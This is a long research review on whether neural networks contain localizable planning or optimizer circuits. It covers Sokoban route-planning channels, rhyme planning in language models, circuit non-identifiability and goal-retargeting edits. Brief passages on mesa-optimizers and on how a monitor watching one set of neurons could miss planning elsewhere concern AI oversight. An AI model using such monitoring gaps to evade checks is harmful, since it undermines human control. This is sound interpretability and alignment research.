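The network starts a route by activating path channels near boxes and targets. It then extends the route with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If "push right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it on the square to the left. Other kernels turn the route, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. Because the route grows from both ends, a gap of 12 squares takes 6 steps to close instead of 12 if each end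 advances one square per step.

Walls produce negative activity in the path channels. The same kernels carry this activity back along the route, which weakens the route and lets another route take over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighboring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and in 49% for those that hold moves due soon.

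When two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and removed the kernels connecting "push down" to "push right". Both routes then stayed active. The proposed mechanism predicts this specific failure, but they showed it on only one level.

Only the channels for moves due soon compete in this way, so the network can store plans to push one box rightward across a square now and another box downward across the same square later.

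Finally, the next-move channels select the part of the plan that applies at the player's current position. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited these channels to indicate a different move, the network made that move about 99% of the time. Editing the box channels worked 86% of the time. The neurons that seemed to store the capitals failed a comparable test.

### Erasing the plan between moves

Taufeeque and colleagues then knocked out the channels' memory. Before each move, they set the chosen channels' stored values to zero and had the network recompute them from the previous view of the board. The channels could still help choose the move but could no longer carry information from earlier in the game.

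The drops below are shares of the intact network's success rate. It solved 76.6% of these medium-difficulty levels, which gives the approximate rates in the last column:

| Memory erased in | Drop in success | Drop per channel | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 0.98% | 32% |
| A random 37 path channels | 41.3% | 1.12% | 45% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% | 0.28% | 69% |

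The fairest comparison is between the two sets of 37 channels. Erasing the path channels did almost four times as much damage, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Taufeeque and colleagues had also classified the channels by their activity, not by how much damage erasing them did.

At first sight, the figures also suggest that the path channels overlap, with the later losses partly repeating the earlier ones. If all 59 channels contributed equally, knocking out 37 of them would lower the success rate by 36.1 percentage points, somewhat less than the observed 41.3. Knocking out the other 22 afterwards lowers it by only another 16.3 points.

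But a network can fail each level only once. Suppose instead that losing a channel spoils a fixed share of the levels the network can still solve. To match the result for 37 channels, that share must be about 1.4%. The predicted drop for all 59 is then

1 − (1 − 0.413)^(59/37) = 57.2%

The observed drop was 57.6%. The apparent overlap could therefore come entirely from how success is scored, as in the earlier example where an interaction disappeared on a logarithmic scale. Two measurements can't establish this model, but they give no reason to assume a more complicated one.

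The random knockouts do count against one kind of redundancy, in which any one box channel could replace the others for its direction. The network has three to six box channels for each direction, and a random choice of 37 path channels leaves at least one box channel intact in every direction more than half the time. If one surviving channel were enough, such a knockout would usually do little harm. Smaller groups of channels might still back each other up, and finding them would require knocking out each direction's channels separately and together.

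### What the memory test leaves out

The 10.5% figure understates how much the other 37 channels matter. They include the next-move channels, which control what the player does but don't need to store information between moves, because the network recalculates them before every move. Disabling them completely would probably ruin play, even though, like the red nucleus in the rabbit experiments, they express a result that forms elsewhere.

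The choice of levels also affects the size of the drop. Guez and colleagues made the medium set by keeping levels that a smaller DRC failed ten times in a row when they reset its memory at every step. That network could still solve about 95% of the easy levels. Erasing the path channels' memory would probably cause a much smaller drop on easy levels, where a player can often succeed without remembering a plan.

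A network trained without this kind of memory can still learn to plan, and can partly make up for lacking it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a feed-forward network that recomputed everything at each move, and a probe could still read its future pushes. It solved 59% of the medium levels, compared with about 32% for the DRC with its path memory erased. The comparison isn't exact because the two networks have different designs, but it resembles the difference between a slow and a fast deletion.

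The replacement values probably matter too. When Taufeeque and colleagues set all 96 channels to their averages at the start of each move, the network solved no levels. The drops from knocking out the path channels and the other channels separately add up to only 68%. Either the two groups partly compensate for each other's loss, or the average values disrupted the network beyond erasing its memory. Erasing all 96 channels by the gentler method would help distinguish these explanations.

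### Are 59 channels a location?

The path channels make up 61% of the network's channels, which is hard to call a small share. But this network only plays Sokoban, so it isn't surprising that most of its memory holds plans. In a network with many other abilities, the same mechanism might take up a tiny fraction of the channels.

The 20 box channels alone may also be enough. They make up 21% of the total, and editing them redirected play nearly as well as editing the box and player channels together. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't report erasing the memory of just those 20. Comparing the effect of doing so with the effect of erasing random sets of 20 path channels would show whether the rest of the plan depends on the box channels.

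Planning has no fixed place on the board, because the network applies the same kernels at every square and a route can form anywhere. It draws on many of the network's channels but is fairly concentrated in the weights. About 0.8 million of the 1.29 million weights belong to the output stage that turns the channels into a move, and the extension kernels are only part of the remainder.

A path channel's activity marks a possible route, and the strength of that activity helps determine whether the network chooses that route. Erasing the channel therefore disrupts proposing, scoring and choosing routes all at once. Kernels are better targets for separating these functions, since removing the ones through which routes compete left the routes in place.

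### An optimizer, but of what?

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about the earlier work, already called the DRC a mesa-optimizer. The 2025 paper argues that the mechanism it describes confirms this. The network does build several candidate routes and select among them by the strength of their activity, which is close to the search that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

It is less clear what objective that strength represents. The training reward favors short solutions, but Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose a longer one. They started it with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, but switched to the shorter one when they left the longer route three squares short. The network seems to favor routes that connect early and strongly. This normally leads to short solutions because short routes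 take less time to build.

This explanation also suggested a way to improve the network. On boards much larger than those used in training, activity along a route faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced the network's output stage, which only accepts 10 by 10 boards. When they also strengthened the kernels that update the channels, the network solved a 40 by 40 level it had failed before. They multiplied the weights by 1.4 according to the main text, but by 1.2 according to the appendix.

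Such a change could help by keeping activity from fading as it spreads. If each square passes on 90% of the previous square's activity, only 21% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the activity no longer fades. If the increase is too large, the activity grows out of control. The appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 board when the weights are multiplied by 1.4.

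General damage rarely makes a network better at something, so this result supports the account of how routes grow. It is weaker evidence that the path channels alone are responsible, because the successful change strengthened the kernels for all channels, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well.

### Four more networks, and some gaps

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in four other DRCs trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method found 28 to 36 box and player channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had channels for both near and distant moves, and kernels that extended routes forward and backward. Competition between directions was clear in most of them. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the researchers examined activity and weights in these four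 networks and did not repeat the memory knockout.

The account of the original network is also incomplete. The kernels match the idealized pattern well when averaged, but most individual kernels differ from it, often by a shift or an extra square or two. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of a wall can change the route the network chooses, for no apparent reason.

The network sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The known mechanism doesn't explain when it switches. A Sokoban plan includes the order in which to move the boxes, and nobody has yet found where the network computes that order.

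## Where is planning ahead in language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can usually continue sensibly from what it has just written, so most text requires little planning. Rhyming couplets are an exception, because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes with the first line and also makes sense. A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end, or it could choose the last word before starting the line and write toward it.

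Both strategies can produce the same couplet, so researchers intervene at the line break, before the model writes the second line. If the model has already chosen that line's last word, changing the activity that represents the word at the line break should change the ending.

### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported the first causal evidence of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model using a transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLPs with features that are easier to interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

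They then suppressed those features and added one for "green" at one token after another. This affected the last word only when done at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed too. With "green" added, a line about moonlight became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

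There is good evidence that this model can write toward a chosen word, but weaker evidence about where the planning happens. The test of different positions used one poem, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the rabbit couplet experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They could change the ending to "mouse" or "house" by editing the model's activity at the line break, but only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a layer they didn't edit.

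### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that

- causes the model to produce it more than one token later (forward planning), and
- causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" after "is". This satisfies the forward condition but probably not the backward one, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

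Under this definition, a model isn't necessarily planning just because a probe can read a future word from its activity. A probe could predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting doesn't require a plan. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case that other researchers had described as planning, in which a probe predicts which animal a model will introduce in the next sentence of a story. They replaced all the activity at the prompt's last token with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Either the model made little use of the information the probe read, or it could get the same information from other tokens.

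### Why only "an" suffered

Hanna and Ameisen's main experiment needs a plan only two tokens long. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to get the article right. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 such descriptions. All five were good at producing "a". The two smallest never produced "an", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

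When a model had correctly chosen "a" or "an", researchers set its features for the planned word to zero. This hurt performance in the "an" cases but had almost no effect in the "a" cases. When a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied those features by five, which greatly improved performance on "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help.

The likely reason is that "a" is the default. Suppose a model favors "a" by 4 points of log odds before considering the noun, and the planned word adds 6 points to the right article:

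| Planned word | Chance of the right article | After removing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 88% | 2% |
| doctor | nearly 100% | 98% |

The plan pushes equally hard in both rows, but the knockout reveals its effect only where the default is wrong. In the real models, the features may have pushed less toward "a", or not at all, and the null result can't distinguish these possibilities.

Hanna and Ameisen also froze the other features while changing the planned-word features, and the effects became much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore work largely by activating other features that promote "an", which makes it less likely that they merely resemble the word "an".

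### Rhymes with little preparation

The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that mark that a line is about to end direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to match. This looks more like improvising a rhyme than choosing it in advance, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but it is a weak form, since any model that rhymes has to get the sound from the first line, even if it does so at the last moment.

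To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines written with and without the intervention, removed their last words, and had the model finish each line while steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines. The intervention had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach.

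There were hints of shorter plans in ordinary prose. Boosting a feature for "night" or "dream" sometimes led a model to prepare for the word, as in "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it.

### Information at the line break, used by one model

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models store at the line break with what they use. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In many of these models, simple probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and the signal was generally stronger in larger models.

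Ma and Rui then patched activity from one prompt into another that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the share of second lines that took on the donor prompt's rhyme when they replaced every layer at one token:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
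| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In single-layer patching, changing the rhyme required patching the last word until around layer 30 of 62 and the line break after that, with a peak of 63% at layer 33.

In the other models, the line break may contain information about the rhyme only because it attends to the word before it. A probe can detect this information even if no later part of the model uses it. But if patching the line break has no effect, that doesn't prove the information is useless, because the model can still access the original word. Testing whether the line break serves as a backup would require blocking access to that word as well.

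### No single head, but five

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads responsible for the handoff in Gemma-3-27B. They patched each head in layers 27 to 45 individually at the line break, and no single patch had a measurable effect.

They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word, and patched the top ones together. Almost no lines took the donor's rhyme when they patched one, two or three heads, but 46% did when they patched five. Replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer gave 63%, so five heads reproduced about three-quarters of that effect.

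In a stricter test, Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word through the five heads to the line break. They changed only the last word's activity, recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into a fresh run of the original prompt. The donor's rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, or 90% of the reference. Patching random sets of heads had no effect at any size, and neither did patching sets chosen for attending to the comma or patching MLPs at the line break.

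If Ma and Rui had tested only single heads, they could easily have wrongly concluded from the null results that the function was distributed. This is the same problem as in the earlier five-part example, but in a real language model.

The jump between three heads and five doesn't require the heads to be backups for one another, though. Suppose the original rhyme starts 10 points of log odds ahead, and patching each head takes away 2:

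| Heads patched | Lead of the original rhyme | Lines with the donor's rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |

Here every head contributes equally and independently. The effect of one head is too small to detect in the 100 lines Ma and Rui sampled for each test. They might have detected it if they had measured the log odds of rhyming words as well as counting rhymes.

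All five heads may not be needed, either. Ma and Rui added heads in order of rank, so the fourth and fifth might produce most of the effect, alone or with some of the top three. Leaving out each head in turn would show whether the five form a minimal effective set. Adding more heads didn't help, and with fifteen the rate on the stricter test fell to 32%.

The samples are also small. Each rate comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 lines per pair, and the 63% reference has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The difference between 46% and 57% may be noise, and the model might use other heads for other rhymes. The contrast with random heads is much more reliable than the exact percentages.

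### Checks on other models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another method. They averaged a model's activity over 85 lines for each rhyme, then added the difference between two rhymes' averages to the activity at a single token. In 23 models, adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They tested 20 pairs of rhymes, with 1,000 couplets for each, so the evidence about Gemma3 27B doesn't come only from Ma and Rui's five pairs of prompts.

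Maar and colleagues also found evidence of backward planning. They took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the ending. Even models with a billion parameters chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Topic could explain part of this, since "night" is a likely ending for a line about stars even without planning. But steering the models toward a new rhyme changed the result even when the first line stayed the same, and topic alone doesn't easily explain that.

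They conclude that such planning is universal in the models they tested, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in couplets. The first test requires only a slight tilt toward the right rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test requires the altered words to make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into the second line. Patching them recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads read from the end of the first line, whereas Ma and Rui's five heads write to the line break. One model could have heads for both steps, but nobody has traced the whole route.

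A knockout in Gemma3 27B suggests that the line break is not the only location of planning. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, the model still rhymed well, but it failed when they blocked both. So although patching shows that the intact model uses the line break, the model can rhyme without it as long as it can attend to the last word.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The line break did encode the previous line's last word. In another test, adding a feature for a chosen word at the line break made that word the first in the new line in 703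 of 720 cases, but did not change the rhyme.

Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, which seems right for models this small. Jacopin also criticizes the original Haiku study for not reporting its steering strength. The best strength varied 25-fold among the smaller models, so a null result at one setting is weak evidence against a plan.

### What kind of optimization is a rhyme?

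Choosing a rhyme is optimization only in a modest sense. If one in 64 sensible endings rhymes, finding one takes 6 bits of optimization on Yudkowsky's scale, whether the model chose the word at the line break or just before writing it.

Haiku comes closest to search as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together before the line began. But this doesn't show that the model scored them against each other. In the "accountant" task, the model has hardly any alternatives to choose between, because the description already determines the noun.

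Gemma's five heads copy information about the first line's ending to a place where later layers can use it. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the heads also help produce the words leading up to the rhyme. The copied information may specify only a rhyme sound, with the word determined later. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3 27B at the line break to end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the target word's probability changed by at most 50 percentage points, and by at most 20 in Gemma2 9B. Steering toward a whole family of rhymes worked better.

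## Is there only one set of parts that explains a behavior?

Ma and Rui's five attention heads affect how Gemma-3-27B rhymes, but nobody has checked whether a different set, found by a different method, would work equally well. Saying that the model plans its rhymes in those five heads assumes that no other set explains the behavior as well.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data they could collect. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

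More than one set of parts can explain a behavior when two parts do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system in which parts A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking that the output is still right. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied.

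Another experiment distinguishes between these explanations. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B implies an output of 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the explanation with both parts remains. This works because the explanations imply different outputs under the intervention, but in a large network, researchers may not know which intervention would tell them apart.

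### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activity above 0.25 as "true", but AND if we set the cutoff at 0.75.

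They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could be running them. This test was stricter, because swapping in activity from another input had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

The figure of 85 circuits probably exaggerates the problem, because it includes the whole network, and adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another. But this way of counting doesn't explain how two different algorithms could both pass the stricter test.

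Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Large language models fit many abilities into their weights, so they may have fewer interpretations than their size suggests, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

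Méloux and colleagues suggest several ways to handle having more than one explanation. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, or set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. A unique explanation may not even be achievable, since classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

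The first option is reasonable for predicting a network's behavior. It is riskier for removing an ability, because even if a circuit reproduces the behavior perfectly, other parts of the network may be able to produce it too.

### Twenty circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative sets of parts in GPT-2 that could do the same task, filling in a missing name. The parts were edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. They searched for a small set of edges that could do the task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set.

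The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the network, and both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two circuits. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The resulting circuits used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. They conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. However, those 11 edges alone could do the task with over 90% accuracy, so the circuits do share a small core.

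They reduced the core further to a chain of three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to a late attention head, and then to the output. This chain was 86.7% accurate alone. They also removed its edges from the otherwise intact network:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, but knocking out any two is enough to disrupt the behavior, so the joint knockouts do point to a location. The first cut already breaks the chain, so it is unclear why the second matters so much.

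When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using these three edges, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. That makes the task easier, because a circuit can copy the first name if the right name always comes first. The alternative circuits may therefore be solving a different problem.

A circuit that works alone may also use a different method from the full network. An attention head uses some inputs to set how much weight each earlier word gets and others to set what it copies from those words. The three-edge chain supplies only the second kind, so the head probably gives all the earlier words similar weight. Each sentence contains the wrong name twice and the right name once, so a head that lowers the scores of the words it copies could get most answers right by lowering the repeated name's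 score more.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are all active when the network runs normally. Testing the circuits in isolation doesn't establish this, because setting 96% of the network's edges to zero produces what Gregory called "a modified total system". If, as their own theory holds, the output is roughly a sum of contributions from many edges, there are so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same total. Such subsets could exist even if the network isn't organized around any of them.

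How much the circuits overlap also depends on the standard for success. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the circuits had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word.

### From Scar to Simba

Yavuz studied twelve neurons for capital cities, which seemed to carry nothing specific to the question. Yavuz also studied two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba first and then answer "Scar".

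For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model score the intermediate answer, Simba, above the final one. Twelve random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group:

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed |
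|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets can arise from simple addition as well as from separate mechanisms. Suppose knocking out any one of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1 point, and these effects add up. If the lead is 3.5 points, knocking out any four neurons flips the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets of four. If the lead is 6.5 points, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and two non-overlapping sets would require 14, more than the group has.

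The results fit this pattern. The neurons' effects were roughly additive. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz warns that the cutoff of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the data.

Yavuz also stresses that these subsets are minimal only within the 12 chosen neurons, so they are not the model's circuit. The selection favored neurons with strong individual effects and could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz did not check the non-overlapping subsets by having the model write out its answers. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activity from an unrelated question also did damage.

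### Big parts recur, small parts vary

Even if each question had only one circuit, the circuits for different questions might not match. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each question, they estimated how much every unit affected the answer and took the top 10% as that question's circuit. They defined a task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of its questions' circuits.

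They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they knocked out the circuits and compared the damage:

specificity gap = loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits

| Unit | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
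| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of large components were stable from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

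Addition was a partial exception. Removing the large components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. A circuit of large components can therefore be fairly specific to one ability.

The method used to find a circuit sometimes affected which components it included more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits with an average overlap of 23%, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks produced circuits with an average overlap of 56%.

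### What this means for an "optimizer circuit"

Suppose a researcher finds 40 attention heads and MLPs that a network needs in every position that calls for planning. These components would pass the usual tests for an optimizer circuit even if the network needed them for everything it does. To check, the researcher could find circuits of similar size for tasks that don't involve planning and knock those out too. If that harms planning just as much, the 40 components probably aren't specific to planning.

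Using neurons instead may solve that problem, but a set of neurons specific to planning in one position might have little in common with the set for the next. The chess results give some evidence of this for heads, since L12H12 stood out in some types of puzzle but not in others. A monitor that watched only the neurons found in one position could miss planning in others.

We can find a circuit that can plan and still not know how to stop the network from planning, because other circuits may be able to take its place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class of explanations that fit equally well. For a planner, that would mean reporting the alternative circuits along with the one the search found first.

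### Different circuits, same computation?

Several valid circuits could still be versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* using a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words that ranged from rare to common.

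In the largest model, repeated searches at the same word frequency found circuits that overlapped by only 38.5%. Circuits for different frequencies overlapped almost as much, by 36.6% on average. Most of the variation therefore came from the search, so the low overlap between frequencies is weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges did. They started with the edges that the search had chosen in all five conditions (four frequency ranges and a mixture) and added those chosen in only one condition. The resulting gain in accuracy in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in that condition. Edges chosen in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model.

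They also swapped each model's internal state between inputs with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, and swaps between rare and common words worked about as well as swaps between words of similar frequency. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between circuits, because it doesn't depend on which edges the search selected.

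The tests could also detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or use a memorized table, depending on a cue. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Copying is a favorable case, though, because every input calls for the same simple operation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers find and test circuits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether different circuits amount to the same mechanism.

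Showing that the circuits found for a planner share a region takes different evidence from showing that they share an algorithm. They share a region if different search methods return the same components more often than chance, and if knocking out those components stops the planning while knocking out comparable sets does not. It would also help if a search that excluded those components failed to find a working planner.

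Circuits that run the same algorithm should make the same mistakes on positions where other algorithms would choose differently. They should also respond alike when an experimenter changes an intermediate result, such as the expected reply to a move. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same way of extending routes in all the Sokoban networks but had to identify the planning channels separately in each, which suggests that an algorithm can vary less between networks than its location does.

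## Which experiments can show what knockouts cannot?

If a component holds a network's objective, changing that component should make the network pursue a different goal just as competently. An edit that did this would be better evidence about the component than a loss of performance, because almost any damage can make a network worse at its task, while redirecting it is much harder. Removing Filan's liver would ruin his finances, for example, but no adjustment to it would make him work skillfully toward a different bank balance.

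### Moving the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried such edits on a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

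Mini and colleagues inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, and found 11 that mark where the cheese is. They replaced those channels' activity with activity from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

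Setting a single number in one of these channels to a high value often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers removed the real cheese, targeted every square in turn, and scored the direct path to it by the probabilities p that the network gave to the n steps:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 means a 2.6% chance of reaching the target square without a wrong step. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location.

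Mini and colleagues call the network's goals "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The edits at least partly support "retargetable". Redundancy is less certain, because 11 channels can carry the same information without being able to compensate if one is removed. Testing for redundancy would require knocking out several channels at once.

A redirected agent may also have the same goal as before but a false belief about the maze. An agent that seeks cheese will walk to the wrong square if its input misplaces the cheese, and editing the channels may cause the same error later in the network's processing. A better test of the goal would make the network seek a different object wherever that object appears. The edits to the Sokoban network's path channels don't test the goal either, since they changed the network's plan but not the goal it served.

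### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious version of this edit in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, as a way to make AI systems safe. The proposal assumes that a system contains a general search process whose target can be changed, and an internal concept that matches what its designers want. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's target. If this worked, it would also be strong evidence that the search is a separate part of the system.

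Commenters doubted that trained networks would be built this way. One argued that search takes more computation than heuristics, so a network might compare only a few plans, and most of the work would be choosing which plans to consider. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could change the search target, but most of the heuristics would be useless.

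Wentworth replied that some heuristics work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance found by ignoring the walls is a useful guide to any destination. He also expected a general search to generate new heuristics for itself. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises a separate difficulty, that the system's concept of what we want may be too fuzzy to serve as a target.

The objection about heuristics also applies to failed edits, because an experimenter can edit exactly the right part of a network and still leave it much worse at pursuing its new goal. Suppose a network's heuristics propose ten of 1,024 possible plans, drawn at random from the best 64, and its objective picks the best of the ten. On average, that plan ranks about sixth overall, or 7.4 bits of optimization. An experimenter then finds the objective and replaces it with an unrelated one. The heuristics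 still propose plans suited to the old goal, which are no better than random for the new one. The best of ten random plans ranks about 93rd on average, or 3.5 bits.

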